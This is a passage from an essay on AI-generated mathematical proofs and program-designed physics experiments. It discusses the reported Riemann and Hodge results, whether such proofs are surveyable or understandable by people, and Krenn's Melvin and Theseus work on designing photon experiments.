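On 2 December Olga Holtz of the University of California, Berkeley, published a six-page note called "The Riemann Hypothesis for humans", written with help from ChatGPT. According to MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026), it reduces the hypothesis to a single inequality. Holtz defines a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on). She proves that the hypothesis is true if this sum, taken up to *T*, never grows much faster than *T*². A zero off the critical line would force the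 sum above that limit. But she doesn't prove that the sum stays below it. A mathematician reading the note can understand why the inequality would prove the hypothesis, but still has to rely on the Lean proof for the inequality itself.

Two much longer accounts, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages, try to put the whole proof into ordinary mathematical language. AI systems did much of the writing, and nobody had fully reviewed either account when Root.cz described them. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that in early December no journal had published a complete, readable account, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had not decided whether to award its million-dollar prize. It also reports that James Maynard, who won the Fields Medal for his work on primes, was "super excited" that someone had solved the problem but noted that no human yet fully understood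 the proof.

The proof that Alpöge released in November was unsurveyable and partly illegible. Andrew Granville, a number theorist at the Université de Montréal, called the release "garbled", according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*. Sernau's team removed most of it without losing any of the main theorems.

It is too early to call the reasoning itself unsurveyable, because a later version may be short enough to survey. The four-colour theorem is a better example of unsurveyable reasoning, because nobody has found a proof that a person could read in full. By 1997 Neil Robertson and his colleagues had cut the list of map arrangements to 633, but they still needed a computer to check them.

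### The Hodge proof

In October 2026, OpenAI released mathematical results from an unreleased model, including a proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Clay Institute's prize problems. The conjecture is, roughly, that certain abstract features of a shape defined by polynomial equations always come from smaller shapes inside it that are also defined by polynomial equations.

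The number theorist Dongryul Kim told the *Financial Times* that this result had removed several technical difficulties from his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof yet. Life.ru's *Ответ есть, а объяснения нет*, which retells the interview, adds that mathematicians still have to check the proof.

Kim's doubt is therefore more serious than the complaints about the Riemann proof. A reader who gets stuck in a proof can't tell at first whether the step is deep, badly explained or wrong. Once several proof-checking kernels have accepted the proof, she knows that it isn't wrong and that more work will be worthwhile. Without that check, she may spend months trying to understand a mistake. For now it is safest to call the Hodge proof illegible, since that word doesn't imply a particular cause.

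Another result from the October release was easier to understand. It proved a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which says only that no zeros have a real part above some fixed number less than 1. OpenAI's manuscript ran to 49 pages, but a few weeks later Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University said he had condensed the argument to half a page, according to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*. Radziwiłł was well placed to do this because the work drew on techniques he and Alexander Dunn had developed earlier (kwnorton, 2026, *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann*).

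### Whether the mathematics is still human

Ana Caraiani, a number theorist at Imperial College London, considers the Riemann proof largely an achievement of human thought, because the AI relied on mathematical structures people had created, such as Stepanov's method and theta lifts.

A smaller result from August 2026 also supports her. Mathematicians had proved that slightly more than 5/12 of the zeta function's zeros lie on the line where Riemann expected them all to be. Alpöge and Ralph Furman, using Claude, raised this to slightly more than 2/3. Ye (2026), in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line*, then used older papers by human mathematicians to give a new proof of a bound of this kind, and asked whether someone could have combined those papers' methods 26 years earlier. If so, Claude noticed a connection that people had missed between ideas they already had.

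Terence Tao, another Fields Medallist, is more worried about what happens after the proof. He uses "penumbra" for the knowledge that surrounds a proof when people find it themselves. A mathematician who has worked on a problem for years knows which approaches fail and why, and which steps of the final argument are important and which are only technical. She puts some of this knowledge in her paper, and readers can ask her for the rest. Tao noted that with the Riemann proof there is at least a human author to consult, but Alpöge has said that he doesn't yet understand all of the proof.

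Tao compared this kind of work to strip-mining, which takes everything of value and leaves the landscape barren. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* connects his remark with the Riemann proof. "We've learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did," he said. This seems too pessimistic about the Riemann proof now that Rubinstein and Holtz have extracted ideas from it. But Tao's concern about the penumbra remains, because a 15-step summary doesn't include the other approaches Claude tried or why they failed.

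### New concepts inside a proof

Caraiani's point suggests that a proof written in Lean could be unsurveyable but never untranslatable, because people created Lean and Mathlib. Alpöge's code depends directly only on Mathlib, so anyone could in principle keep replacing its new terms with their definitions until only Mathlib's vocabulary remained.

A translation into familiar terms might exist in principle but be too long to write or read. Suppose a proof starts with one short definition, and each of the next forty definitions uses the previous one twice. All forty-one would fit on a page or two, but writing out the last in terms of the first would take 2⁴⁰ copies of the first, which is more than a trillion.

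One might also object that a new definition can introduce a new concept even if we can replace it with older words. We could replace "prime" everywhere with "whole number greater than 1 that can't be divided exactly by any smaller number except 1", but people without the idea of a prime would have been unlikely to discover much number theory. Similarly, a machine's proof might define, somewhere in its millions of lines, a property that organises the whole argument and that no mathematician has thought of.

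This is a good objection to the view that machine proofs contain only human ideas, but it doesn't show that any part of them is untranslatable. Lean requires an exact definition of every term, so the machine must provide what the chemists can't find for "K". The mathematicians may still not know what the definition is *for*, like a visitor who has learned how the wood-sellers set their prices but doesn't see the point of pricing wood that way.

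If a machine's concept had a very long definition, it would be hard to learn for the same reason that a long proof is hard to survey. The case that a concept is unlearnable would be stronger if its definition were short, the machine used it successfully in many proofs, and mathematicians who had worked with it for years still couldn't predict anything from it without calculating.

Nobody has reported a concept like this in the Riemann proof. Rubinstein's account uses elliptic curves, complex multiplication and theta functions, which number theorists have studied for more than a century. But people who summarise a proof tend to describe the parts they already have words for, so a new concept is what they would be most likely to leave out. Mathematicians could look for one in the 76,000-line version by finding the definitions that many parts of the proof depend on and checking whether any lacks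 a familiar name.

### Experiments that a program designed

Physicists can simulate a design and sometimes build it, but they have no equivalent of the kernel that checks a formal proof. In 2016 Mario Krenn and his colleagues described Melvin, a program that designs experiments with entangled photons. Measurements of entangled particles are correlated in a way that separate descriptions of each particle cannot explain.

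Melvin combined standard laboratory parts such as mirrors, crystals and beam splitters at random and calculated what each combination would do. It kept those that produced the kind of entanglement the physicists wanted, then removed unnecessary parts. Krenn knew what every part did, but some of the designs baffled him.

One of them worked in the calculations, but Krenn couldn't at first see why. He eventually realised that it used an idea from a 1991 experiment by Xin Yu Zou, Li Jun Wang and Leonard Mandel. Suppose that two crystals can each emit a pair of photons, and that a weak laser makes it likely that only one of them does. If the paths from the two crystals overlap exactly, the photons' route doesn't show which crystal they came from. According to quantum mechanics, the photons are then in a combination of both possibilities. If a device between the crystals also changes the polarisation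 of the first crystal's photons from horizontal to vertical, the result is a combination of "both vertical" and "both horizontal", which is an entangled state. In 2017 Krenn and his colleagues named this "entanglement by path identity".

They also found a way to draw such experiments. Each photon path is a dot, and each crystal is a line between the two paths into which it emits photons. Suppose four paths, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, each lead to a detector. For every detector to register one photon, the lines for the crystals that emit must touch each dot exactly once. With lines *ab*, *cd*, *ac* and *bd*, this can happen in two ways, *ab* with *cd* or *ac* with *bd*, and the four photons end up in a combination of the two. A physicist can see this from the drawing without calculating the quantum state.

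None of the four senses fits Melvin's design well. Krenn could read it and check it step by step, it was not especially long, and the idea behind it was already in the literature. His only difficulty was that he hadn't seen how that idea applied. The grandmasters often had the same difficulty with AlphaZero's moves.

In 2021 Krenn and other colleagues made this kind of understanding easier with a program called Theseus, which works directly with the drawings. It starts with every possible line, finds settings that produce the desired state, and then removes lines one by one as long as the experiment still works. The final drawing often has so few lines that people can see the principle and use it in other experiments. Later, Sören Arlt, Krenn and their colleagues trained a language model to write one short program for a whole family of experiments instead of a separate design for each. If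 the program produces correct designs for four, six and eight photons, a physicist can read it to find the pattern the designs share.

These methods change the machine's output to give people a better chance of understanding it. Sernau's team did something similar by writing a longer but more readable version of the Riemann proof. Such methods work only if the solution has a simple structure to find.

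Krenn's designs for gravitational-wave detectors are a harder case. These detectors measure tiny changes in distance with laser beams that run along arms several kilometres long. In 2025 Krenn, Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari published 50 program-generated designs that did better in simulations than the best human plans for future detectors. Many of the program's early designs were too complicated for people to understand. Adhikari's team spent months studying one that sent the light around an extra ring, several kilometres long, before it reached the sensor. They concluded that the ring probably reduced quantum noise by a principle that Russian theorists had described decades earlier but nobody had tried in practice.

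The designs that people still can't explain are at worst unsurveyable, since each consists of familiar mirrors and lasers with every distance and reflectivity specified. They are also less certain than the Riemann proof, because a simulation can leave out something that matters in a real detector, and physicists who don't know why a design works are less likely to notice what is missing.

In a 2022 article on scientific understanding and AI, Krenn and his colleagues adopted a test from the philosopher Henk de Regt: a scientist understands a theory if they can recognise its characteristic consequences without doing the exact calculations, as experts in quantum mechanics often can. By this test, Krenn understands path identity, since he can look at a drawing and say what state the photons will be in. He and his colleagues added that a machine would count as understanding something if it could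 pass that understanding on to a human expert. Melvin doesn't meet this standard, because it produced only a design and Krenn had to find the explanation himself.
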